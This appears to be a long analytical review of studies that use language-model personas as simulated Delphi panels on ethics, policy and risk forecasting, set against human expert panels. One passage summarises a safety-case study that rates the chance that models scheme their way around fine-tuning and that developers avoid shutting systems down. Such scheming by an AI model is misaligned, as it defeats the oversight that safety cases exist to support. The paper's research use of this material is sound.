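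Checking whether a verdict stays steady and survives a change of base model can expose an accidental consensus, but not a moral mistake that the models share. It is unclear how much else these checks show. The Gemma experiment shows that a model's verdicts can become steadier without its judgment improving. Models from different companies also tend to give the same moral reasons, so a verdict can survive a change of base model because of what the models have in common.

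Persistent disagreement may be more informative than agreement. Most of these models are easily swayed, so if two of them hold opposite verdicts through several rounds, the case probably contains a serious conflict or the question is ambiguous. This applies only if each model's verdict is steady. The small model Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 percent of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, partly because it kept changing its verdict.

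### Could it predict what ethicists would say?

A more modest claim is that the panel's consensus predicts what a human ethics committee will conclude. This avoids the problem of moral truth, and researchers can test it by giving the same case to both. It is also plausible, since language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study in which one rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. A hospital might want a cheap forecast of its committee's objections before the committee meets.

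However, sounding like an expert is a poor test of how well a model predicts. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to ethical dilemmas from models and from people without expert training. The models scored much higher on measures of wording but about the same on similarity of meaning, so a model's answer may look expert largely because of its vocabulary.

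Ethicists disagree, so a good forecast of their views has to reproduce the range of opinion as well as the most common answer. Hosseini and colleagues cite findings that language models' answers vary less than people's and exaggerate majority views. Discussion rounds would tend to make this worse by drawing opinions that are already too similar even closer together.

Personas based on moral theories have a different fault, which is that they follow their theories too rigidly. The deontologist on Zohny's panel rejected the tie lottery outright because it gave some groups extra weight. Zohny suspects that a human participant would have been more flexible. A panel with one seat for each theory also doesn't represent the profession, since ethicists do not divide equally among theories and many draw on several. We therefore can't infer from the four-to-two votes that two-thirds of ethicists would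 favour the tie lottery.

Researchers also need to decide which human judgment the panel should predict, because ethicists may give one judgment privately, another in committee and a third when they are alone again. Experiments with people have produced conflicting results about which way discussion shifts judgments, so a simulated panel could match a committee's verdict while misrepresenting what its members believe. Tests of the forecast should collect all three judgments.

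### Could it serve as a map of arguments?

Zohny judges ADEPT by the variety of arguments it brings out, whether readers can trace them, and how they change when the panel's members change. On this view, the transcript matters more than the vote. This emphasis is close to Turoff's purpose for the policy Delphi.

The advantage is that a reader can assess an argument without trusting its source. If the disability-rights advocate says that a prognosis score overstates the risk to some disabled patients, the hospital can check how researchers validated the score. The point is worth checking even if o3 wrote every speech, and would be even if the other five personas had ignored it. Personas can also suggest options that the organiser missed. The nurse proposed a longer trial of treatment, of five to seven days, with adjustments for disabled patients. A map would have a place for that proposal,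 which Zohny's ballot did not.

Some of the factual claims on the map may be false. The care ethicist supported its claims about distress and public confidence with two citations that Zohny found inaccurate. A lawyer would need to check the legal arbiter's statements about English law. Checking could take up much of the time the simulation saved, especially for a committee without the relevant expertise.

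A missing argument is harder to notice than a bad one, and a single base model could leave out the same consideration whatever persona it plays. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that all the frameworks in the Gemma study came from Western philosophy. The theories on Zohny's panels have a similar background. If an organiser doesn't think to include another tradition, the resulting map will look complete without it.

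An organiser who wants a map also has little reason to seek consensus, especially since the bare Delphi procedure that Jiang and colleagues tested reduced the number of distinct claims. Later rounds are useful if panelists reply to each other, as when the nurse told the care ethicist that turning a patient away also damages trust, but harmful if panelists only drop their objections. The organiser should therefore keep every first-round argument in the final record, including those from panelists who later changed their votes.

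Researchers can at least test how completely a simulated panel lists the moral considerations in a case. They could ask a group of ethicists to list the considerations in a new case before seeing any model's answer, then count how many of these the panel also listed. They could also ask the ethicists which of the panel's additional arguments were worth including. Neither test would require the ethicists to agree on a verdict.

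## Simulated panels on policy questions

A panel judging a policy has to consider both its effects and how much they matter. Three studies from 2025 put policy questions to simulated Delphi panels. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* asked how generative AI would develop. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* asked how likely certain doubts about an AI system's safety were to be justified. *PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) asked how strongly regulators should protect students, data and other things at stake when schools use generative AI.

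| Study | Panel | Rounds | Feedback | Output | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* | 5 or 15 personas on GPT-4o-mini | Five | New questions based on average ratings | Themes and proposals | None |
| *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* | 50 personas on GPT-4o-mini | Up to five | Group statistics and individual answers | Probabilities | 100 forecasting questions |
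| Khan and Prithula | Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3, without personas | Two | Mean scores, plus unattributed scores and reasons | Weights | None |

### Two forecasting panels

In the generative AI study, software gave each persona a random nationality, education and career. An organising agent, also GPT-4o-mini, turned the panelists' written answers into statements for them to rate from 1 to 5. It used the average ratings to write the next round's open questions, and the software removed near-duplicates. The panelists answered new questions each round instead of revising old answers, so there was no convergence to measure, and the researchers did not test for consensus. They call the bandwagon effect negligible because language models don't differ in strength of personality, but a better reason is that these panelists never saw the group's ratings.

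The researchers ran the study 12 times, three times for each combination of panel size and number of responses. Geopolitical tension and the need for collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11, ethics in 9 and privacy in only 2. Repeating the study helps separate persistent themes from one-off ideas, but a theme may persist because of the opening questions or the base model's tendencies. The researchers could not tell which of these explained why inequality or geopolitics always came up first.

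The output is more a list of ideas than a forecast. It includes trade zones with shared AI rules and "AI embassies" where countries would settle disputes and do joint research. Few of its predictions have a date or a probability, so most will be hard to check. The model's training data ended in October 2023, about 15 months before the study, which is a long time in this field.

The safety-case panel's answers are easier to check. The panel considered eight doubts about an argument that an AI system would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. It rated seven of the doubts 62 to 73 percent likely to be justified, including 67 percent for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, that models might scheme their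 way around fine-tuning. Over ten repeated runs, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 points.

Before using the panel on the safety case, the researchers tested it on 100 resolved questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. But a panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 percent of the events happened, a panel that answered "35 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel's forecasts were in fact less extreme than the human ones. The panel's forecasts also tended to be wrong more often when the panelists disagreed, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

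The final probability was a weighted average in which a panelist's weight was one divided by the standard deviation of its answers across rounds. A panelist with a standard deviation of 2 points therefore counted five times as much as one with a standard deviation of 10. The researchers took consistency as a sign of reliability, but a panelist that ignored every good argument would also be consistent. If a panelist never changed its answer, its standard deviation would be zero and the formula would fail unless the software set a minimum.

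### Turning ratings into weights

Khan and Prithula needed weights for a question that cannot be answered with data. They defined "inherent protection entitlement" as the strength of the duty to protect something, regardless of current technology or of how likely or severe the harm would be. The panel scored six things from 5 to 10. Before scoring, each of the three models had to restate the task in its own words. Khan and Prithula would have excluded any model that misunderstood it, but all three passed.

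After the second round, the weight for each item was the plain average of its three scores. For society, the scores were 9, 8.5 and 8.5, so the weight was

$$\frac{9 + 8.5 + 8.5}{3} = 8.67$$

The table shows how the panel reached its weights. "Knowledge" stands for the truth and reliability of what schools teach, and "processes" for teaching, assessment and governance.

| Item | Rater 1, both rounds | Rater 2, first | Rater 2, second | Rater 3, first | Rater 3, second | Weight |
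|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 9.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Society | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.67 |
| Data | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Institutions | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 |

Rater 2's first-round scores in this table come from its second-round explanations, such as "Increased (from 8)" for knowledge. Khan and Prithula's table instead lists them as 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 from top to bottom, which looks like a copying error because rater 2's first-round reasons are also in the wrong rows. For example, the reason beside "knowledge" is about society.

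The error makes the panel look more united than it was. Khan and Prithula measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. After the first round, it was 0.92 on the printed scores, but it is about 0.75 with rater 2's scores in the right rows. A second measure, which tracks agreement on the ranking, falls from 0.98 to 0.87, below the 0.90 that Khan and Prithula treat as near-complete consensus.

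The panelists seem to have received the wrong figures as well. Rater 3 cited a mean of 7.67 for data, which is correct only with the misplaced score. Rater 1 cited the 0.92 when explaining why it kept all its scores. Rater 2 then changed five of its six scores, and the final weights were within about a third of a point of rater 1's original scores on every item. Rater 2 gave a reason for each change, but it had also seen the means, so the study can't show whether it learned something or followed the group.

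The choice of scale can also change which regulation the weights favour. Suppose one regulation would do one unit of good for students, and another would do two units of good for institutions. With the panel's weights, the second regulation wins by 11.33 to 10. If the panel had expressed the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 5, with the same distances between scores, students would have a weight of 5 and institutions 0.67, and the first regulation would win by 5 to 1.33. An organiser who wants to use weights this way should ask panelists directly how much harm to one thing they would accept to prevent harm to another.

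Khan and Prithula accept that nobody can currently verify the weights from outside, and they reasonably recommend the method for early scoping, with human experts checking the results. But they also write that the panel "confirms" the priority of protecting people, when the fact that three models gave students the maximum score shows only that the models agree. Even that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies share many errors.

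### Separating facts from values

A policy question usually involves both a factual question about what will happen and a value judgment about what matters more. For a car ban, these could be how many shops would lose customers and whether cleaner air is worth those losses. A single rating from 1 to 7 combines the two, so panelists can give the same rating while disagreeing about both.

Khan and Prithula tried to ask only about values, but the raters also based their scores on factual claims. Rater 2 raised its score for data from 6 to 8 on the grounds that inferences made by AI could do irreversible damage to people's reputations. That claim concerns severity and current technology, both of which the definition had excluded. Rater 3 gave institutions a low score partly because damage to them is, in its view, easier to repair.

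All three raters gave data a final score of 8, which the study labels "unanimous consensus". Suppose one believed that leaked records do permanent damage but considered privacy only moderately important, while another believed that most damage is repairable but cared a great deal about privacy. Evidence that the damage is usually repairable should lower the first rater's score but not change the second's. A regulator who sees only the 8 cannot tell whether to look for better evidence or to hold a debate about how much privacy matters.

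The safety case has a similar problem, since its main claim is that deploying the system poses no "unacceptable" risk. The panel can estimate the chance of an attack, but someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The researchers describe an alternative claim that separates these tasks more clearly: the probability of harm above a stated financial loss or number of deaths is no more than a stated percentage. People could then set the limits, and a panel could estimate whether the system stays within them.

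Human policy Delphi studies already ask about probability and desirability separately. Ojanen and colleagues asked their specialists how probable and how desirable it was that strong global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. About 86 percent rated it desirable or very desirable, but only 28 percent thought it likely or very likely. The average ratings out of 5 were roughly 4.4 for desirability and 2.9 for probability. Averaging the two would give a single score of about 3.7, which looks like mild support.

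Even separate ratings don't show what a panelist would give up to get a desired result, which is often the question a government has to answer. The same specialists rated citizen participation as highly desirable but put it last when they had to rank priorities.

### An index that does not reward agreement

If agreement on a policy is a poor measure of a panel's success, one alternative is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) use in *How Deliberation Happens*. The DRI measures whether people agree on policy preferences to a similar degree as they agree on the reasons behind them.

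To calculate it, researchers first ask each participant to rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and to rank a small number of policies. In one case, citizens discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The considerations included a factual claim, that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and a value claim, that nobody should develop World Heritage areas. The policies ranged from closing the road to paving it.

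The researchers then compare every pair of participants. They calculate one correlation between the pair's ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means the two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means they put everything in opposite orders. The gap between the two correlations shows how badly the pair's reasons and preferences fit together. In the form used by Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the index is

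$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |c - p|$$

where *n* is the number of pairs, *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* is its correlation on policies. Here is an invented example with three people.

| Pair | Considerations | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. A and C disagree about nearly everything, but their disagreement about policies roughly matches their disagreement about the considerations. Now suppose all three adopt the same policy ranking without changing their views on the considerations. The gaps become 0.2, 1.2 and 0.9, and the DRI falls to −0.53. A Delphi study would record perfect consensus, even though the panelists' preferences now match their reasons less closely than before.

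Among the citizens discussing the rainforest road, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that the participants had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading political claims had divided them over what to do. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied.

The DRI doesn't measure whether the reasons are true or the values are good. It also lists factual and value claims together, so it doesn't separate these two parts of a policy question. A group of identical panelists would score a perfect 1 before anyone spoke, so the index is risky to use on copies of a language model without also measuring how different they are.

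### How models compared with citizens

Flechtner applied the index to groups of five models discussing 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models spoke in random order for two rounds and read the full transcript, with no facilitator's summary. They completed the survey before and after the discussion, and saw their earlier answers the second time. The 1,980 runs, which *Can LLMs deliberate?* also reports, covered 11 set-ups with models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A third of the runs were controls with no discussion.

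| Measure | Models | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in DRI | +0.029 | +0.099 |
| Difference between members' answers before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that difference | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The models discussed the issues as politely and thoroughly as people did, but their DRI rose less than a third as much. It rose only when the prompt asked them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. Even then, the gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of −0.004 to 0.076. The DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. It fell on more contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

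Flechtner concludes that models imitate deliberation without actually deliberating. But the low diversity is partly a result of the design. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same prompt, no personas and a temperature of zero, so their initial positions could hardly have differed much. Panelists who already agree also have less room to converge or to raise their DRI. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with a diversity of about 9.5, still half the human figure.

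A smaller experiment with 60 discussions dealt with this problem by giving models personas based on real citizens' answers. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, probably because each cluster of opinion got one seat whatever its size. On one topic, three of the five seats represented 5 of the 29 citizens. The DRI still did not improve. The personas came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas citizens came to agree more about both, especially policies.

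The result shows only that the models' reasons moved closer together while their policy rankings did not. Flechtner reads it as a sign that models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, but if they had done that successfully, the fit between the two would have improved, and so would the DRI.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion caused models to change their positions. Personas based on Korean census data debated policy questions in groups of six for three rounds, and each persona read the full transcript. Between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. In a control condition, each persona saw only its own earlier statements. For five of the six models tested, these groups ended up, on average, in nearly the same place as the groups that read the full transcript. Reminding personas of their starting position sharply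 reduced the movement, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the other panelists' arguments.

Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real citizens who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at first, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after they had deliberated. The researchers built 498 personas from the survey records of real respondents and ran them on each of the six models. Support ranged across the models from 29 to 89 percent at first and from 31 to 49 percent after three rounds of debate. All six simulated panels would have stopped construction, although every model correctly stated the real panel's decision when asked directly.

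The simulated debates were open, and they lacked the expert presentations and questions included in the real deliberation. An anonymous Delphi panel might do better, but an organiser has no good reason to treat a simulated panel's preferred policy as a forecast of what the public would choose after discussion.

### Mapping options instead of seeking agreement

A policy Delphi suits simulated panels better than a consensus Delphi does, because the arguments can be useful even if the votes are not, as with Zohny's ventilator debates. For example, a reader can assess the idea of "AI embassies" without knowing how many personas liked it. The value of a final agreement score depends on the panelists' independence and judgment, and model groups often agree too readily, as Shao found when replaying human discussions.

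The case for mapping is not yet strong. Jang and colleagues found that personas nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during debate, and suggest using simulations to bring out arguments. But they had no record of real people's arguments, so they couldn't test how complete or representative the simulated ones were. On one housing question in their survey, 98.8 percent of the personas put building dedicated housing among their top two options, compared with 33.7 percent of people. A map from such a panel could easily omit options that many people prefer.

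A policy Delphi also depends on advocates who really disagree, and Flechtner found that models rarely defended incompatible positions. An organiser can assign opposing positions, since mapping a debate requires arguments more than sincere advocates. But in Turoff's method, panelists also rate how desirable each option is, and simulating those ratings has the same weaknesses as simulating a consensus. People should supply the ratings, preferably those the policy would affect.

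The facilitator also has to avoid inventing arguments to fill gaps in the map. The basic Delphi prompt that Jiang and colleagues used forbids the facilitator from adding any policy option or counterargument that no panelist raised, and an organiser could put the same rule in a policy Delphi prompt.

In Khan and Prithula's panel, rater 2 first gave institutions more protection than data or teaching processes, describing schools as essential for delivering education. The other two raters put institutions last, treating them as a means to other ends. By the second round, rater 2 had also put them last, so the final weights did not reflect the disagreement. A policy Delphi would have kept both positions and the reasons for them, so that teachers, parents and students could say which they found more convincing.

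## How simulated panels compare with human Delphi panels

The most direct way to check a simulated panel is to give it a questionnaire that human experts have already answered. Researchers have done this with questionnaires on pathology, cyberattacks, melting ice sheets, office design and several branches of medicine. None of these studies aimed to test moral judgment, and in many of them the simulated panelists never saw one another's answers.

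### Five answers from one model

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study on how AI will change pathology by 2030. In the original, published in 2023, 24 experts answered 180 questions on scales from 1 to 7. They reached consensus, defined as an interquartile range of at most 1 in the final ratings, on 141 questions (78.3 percent). The replication used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, all available in mid-2024. Each model answered every question five times at each of three temperatures, and the researchers applied the same consensus rule to each set of five ratings.

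| Questions with "consensus" | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | 100.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% |

Every combination beat the human panel, but the study did not simulate a panel. All five ratings came from one model answering one prompt, without personas, and the model never received feedback or revised an answer. The prompt included a statement that the model's answers would stay anonymous to the other experts, but there were no other experts. Pantanowitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models can successfully simulate a medical Delphi study.

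The percentages therefore measure how consistently a model repeats itself, which it does almost by definition at a temperature of 0. GPT-3.5 scored 83.3 percent only because it gave no numerical ratings on 30 of the 180 questions. Its ratings met the rule on all of the other 150.

The 39 questions that divided the experts are arguably the most useful result of the original study, because they show where the field is uncertain. The models' answers did not indicate which questions these were. Across the six runs at the two higher temperatures, a model's five ratings failed to meet the consensus rule on 7.4 percent of the questions the experts had agreed on and 5.1 percent of the questions that had divided them. Raising the temperature adds random variation, which is a poor substitute for expert disagreement about hard questions.

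Pantanowitz and colleagues also report that higher temperatures brought the models' ratings closer to the experts'. To judge this, they mainly counted the questions on which the two differed significantly. Llama 3's ratings differed on 46.1 percent of questions at a temperature of 0, while GPT-3.5's differed on only about 3 percent at the higher temperatures.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the significance test, which is less likely to detect a difference when a model's ratings are scattered. Suppose six experts rate a statement 4, twelve rate it 5 and six rate it 6. A model that answers 6 five times differs significantly from them, with a *p* below 0.01. If it instead answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, its median is still 6, but the difference is no longer significant. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed how often GPT-4o's median equalled the experts' median, from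 46.1 to 46.7 percent of questions.

### Copies of real experts

The first serious comparison between a human Delphi panel and simulated experts dates from 2023. *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024) started from a human study of the office of the future. Twenty experts had rated the likelihood of 23 short scenarios, such as commuters holding team meetings in self-driving cars, from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely). GPT-4 rated the same scenarios in 20 roles based on the experts' fields. Neither the experts nor GPT-4 were given the other's ratings.

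The average ratings of the simulated and human experts had a correlation of 0.64 and fell on the same side of neutral for 18 of the 23 scenarios. The simulated experts were more positive. They chose "very unlikely" once in 420 ratings, while the human experts chose it 41 times. The simulated experts also agreed with one another far more, with an average standard deviation of 0.47 per scenario, compared with 1.13 for the human experts. When Mueller and colleagues added details about the study to the prompt, the correlation fell to 0.45.

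They then tried to clone each expert, giving GPT-4 the person's name, position and years of experience and telling it to draw on anything the person had published. This was a harder test than the one in *AI-Delphi*, because these experts had given their own answers two years earlier. The clones failed, with a correlation of only 0.11 between expert and clone across 433 pairs of ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.12.

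The group averages had hidden this failure. The experts' ratings varied almost as much within a single scenario (a standard deviation of 1.13) as they did across the whole study (1.20). About nine-tenths of the variance (1.13²/1.20²) therefore came from experts disagreeing about the same scenario, and the clones captured almost none of that disagreement.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that much of an expert's knowledge is never published, so a model cannot learn it. An expert's opinion might also change from one week to the next, and we can't expect a clone to match an expert's answers more closely than the expert would if asked again. A model newer than GPT-4, given more of an expert's writing, might do better. But there is no good evidence that a clone can replace a panelist who has dropped out.

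### Three risk studies run again

*Scalable Delphi* comes much closer to the real procedure, with two rounds and a mediator's anonymous summary between them. In the paper, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz ran separate panels of five personas on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and compared them with three human studies, each of which also used two rounds. Repeating the smallest human study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, while a three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months.

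In the smallest study, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that an attacker with an AI assistant would succeed in developing malware. They were shown five security tasks of increasing difficulty and had to assume for each that it was the hardest the assistant could solve. The briefing put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent. Two human panels gave estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with Panel B lower than Panel A. The simulated panel using GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of Panel A. The one using Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away from Panel A and tended to estimate a higher risk.

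GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to Panel A than Panel B was. But the two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B on average. If researchers had recruited only Panel B, the same simulated panel would have seemed a mediocre match. The expert personas seem to have made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records), the average estimate changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

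Another study asked nine experts to estimate ten quantities in a ransomware scenario at five levels of AI capability. The simulated panels followed the human medians well for probabilities but much worse for counts, as the results for the most capable AI show.

| Quantity | Figure without AI, from the briefing | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
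| Attacks attempted per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The written reasons don't explain why the two models differed so much. Both mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, at about the same rate. They disagreed about how far criminals could get before these obstacles stopped them.

In the third study, from 2019, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human one, but Opus 4.1's was close to the human one, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

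Across the three studies, the simulated panels matched people best near a known starting point and worst on distant extrapolations. Where the briefing supplied the starting point, as in the cybersecurity studies, some of the agreement between people and models only reflects agreement with the briefing. Measuring the simulated panel's advantage over a baseline that always repeats the briefing's figure would show how much judgment the models had contributed.

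Simulated panels have the advantage that an organiser can rerun them when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements from after 2018 to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 percent. The panel therefore responds to evidence, though perhaps too strongly, because the new measurements covered only a few years and were barely distinguishable from no change in the trend. For Greenland, the figure was 0.1 millimetres with an uncertainty of 0.6. Such data may not justify lowering a forecast for the year 2300 from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

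### What the second round contributed

In the ransomware study, *Scalable Delphi* measured how much feedback reduced disagreement among the panelists. Before feedback, two personas on the same base model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, and the same persona on different base models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between base models fell only to 4.4.

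Each panel ran on a single base model, so GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 never saw each other's estimates, and the figures don't show that they resisted each other's arguments. The figures do suggest that a narrow final spread can be misleading. An organiser who ran only one panel would see five experts within about half a point of one another and might conclude that the answer was nearly certain, yet switching to the other base model would move the answer by about nine times that spread.

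Feedback can also make an answer worse. On the ransom question described earlier, it led the one Opus panelist who shared the human experts' reading to abandon that reading. Most of the simulated panelists were therefore answering a different question from the human experts, and the large gap between the two groups' answers was little evidence of a difference in judgment. The reading most simulated panelists chose was defensible, because the underlying risk model asked for the average over all successful attacks. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1 started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

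Lorenz and Fritz had reason to suspect a problem because the simulated estimates fell below the figure in the briefing and the human estimates did not. An organiser with no human panel would have had less evidence of a problem, since four or even all five panelists on the Opus panel would have seemed to agree on a low figure after feedback.

The best evidence that the models' estimates are accurate comes from separate tests on three published benchmarks, which measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's result at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the remaining results and a description of the agents. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for a simple average of the other agents' scores. The estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98.

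However, these tests used a single round, and the researchers averaged the five estimates without a mediator or revision. The results are therefore evidence of the models' knowledge, and perhaps that averaging helps, but not that Delphi feedback does. The three repeated human studies did use feedback, but their questions have no known answers, so *Scalable Delphi* never tests whether a second round makes the panel more accurate.

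A forecasting system called DeLLMphi combined several rounds with checkable outcomes. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, report that the system closed about a quarter of the gap between public forecasters and superforecasters and beat other arrangements of language models. Each panelist also received different examples of superforecasters' work, so the extra rounds may explain only part of the improvement.

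### Human panels with AI assistance

Hybrid designs keep the human experts and give the model a narrower role. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, by two Google researchers, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent and a source of background evidence. The paper first tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert groups on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain. Only some of these groups had used the Delphi method. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95 percent), but the discussion section gives 84 percent of 32 items, and the two figures can't both be right for the same comparison.

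The researchers then recruited six sleep specialists to answer 20 questions about insomnia. Gemini's rating was on the same side as the majority's on 19 of them. The exception was a question about a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed because of its short-term benefits. The specialists gave mixed ratings and worried about limits on prescribing and the lack of long-term data.

Gemini and the specialists differed more in their reasons than in their ratings. The facilitator sorted every written reason into seven types. The specialists used all seven, but Gemini gave no reasons based on practical experience, feasibility, or the stage a patient had reached. A model-only panel would therefore have lacked the considerations that usually come from treating patients. If a persona prompt made Gemini write "in my experience", Gemini would be inventing that experience.

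In the last phase, six senior experts answered detailed questionnaires about endurance and strength training. There was only one round, despite the "Delphi" in the name. The paper reports consensus on more than 90 percent of items, but it uses a generous definition. Items with varied ratings still counted as "conditional consensus" if the experts' reasons seemed compatible, and the facilitator alone decided whether they were. In the strength study, 94 of the 159 items fell into this category and only 60 reached "strong consensus". The facilitator had also written the questionnaire with Gemini's help, so the model was answering questions it had helped write.

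Nello and colleagues instead used AI to rewrite statements that a human panel had rejected. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups of 25, and both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75 percent agreed with it. For one group, human reviewers then rewrote the statements that had failed. For the other, an AI system read the panelists' comments, looked up passages in a fixed library of documents and drafted new versions, which two researchers checked. Everyone then voted again, without knowing whether people or the AI had written the revisions.

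| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| Failed and needed revision | 8 | 15 |
| Passed in the second round | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Net gain, as a share of the failures | 75% | 73% |

The pass rate rose by 39.3 percentage points in the AI group and 21.4 in the human group. The AI group had more failed statements to fix, though, and the two methods did about equally well on the statements they received (last row). The researchers rarely had to correct the AI's drafts.

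Neither figure shows that the revisions caused the gain. Some statements that narrowly fail one vote would pass the next without any changes, and the study had no group that voted again on the original wording. RAND used control groups to address the same problem more than fifty years ago. A reviser can also get a statement approved by making it vaguer or weaker, so a fair test would have independent readers judge whether the new version was still useful. Nello and colleagues write in the abstract that the AI system substantially reduced manual work, but they did not record the reviewers' time.

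### How reliable is the human benchmark?

In the first round of the Nello study, before participants revised their answers, two groups drawn at random from the same 50 people reached consensus on 71.4 and 46.4 percent of the same statements. Critics would reasonably have called a simulated panel a failure if it had missed the first group's result by 25 percentage points, yet the second human group differed by that amount.

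Small panels and sharp cut-offs produce a lot of this noise. Suppose 80 percent of relevant specialists agree with a statement, and it passes if at least 19 members of a random panel of 25 agree. The statement will fail about 22 percent of the time, and two such panels will reach opposite results about a third of the time. A few severe raters can also lower agreement on many statements at once, which could explain much of the gap between the two groups.

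Noise in the human ratings also limits how well any simulation can appear to do. If *n* experts rate each scenario, *s* is the typical standard deviation among them, and *V* is the variance of the scenario averages, then the highest correlation that a perfect simulation could expect is roughly

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{s^2/n}{V}}$$

In Mueller's study, *n* was 20, *s* was 1.13, and the published figures imply that *V* was about 0.16. The ceiling on the correlation is therefore about 0.78, even for a simulation that exactly predicted what such experts think on average. The simulated panel's correlation of 0.64 looks better compared with that ceiling than with 1. But with only 23 scenarios, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

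Human data also have gaps. In the ransomware study, the experts left 13 percent of their answers blank. Only 14 of the 22 ice-sheet specialists' workbooks were usable for the comparison. A human panel's final ratings also reflect feedback, and the false-feedback experiments of the 1970s showed that people will move toward a median the researchers invented. To compare judgment, researchers should therefore compare first-round answers and report the second round separately.

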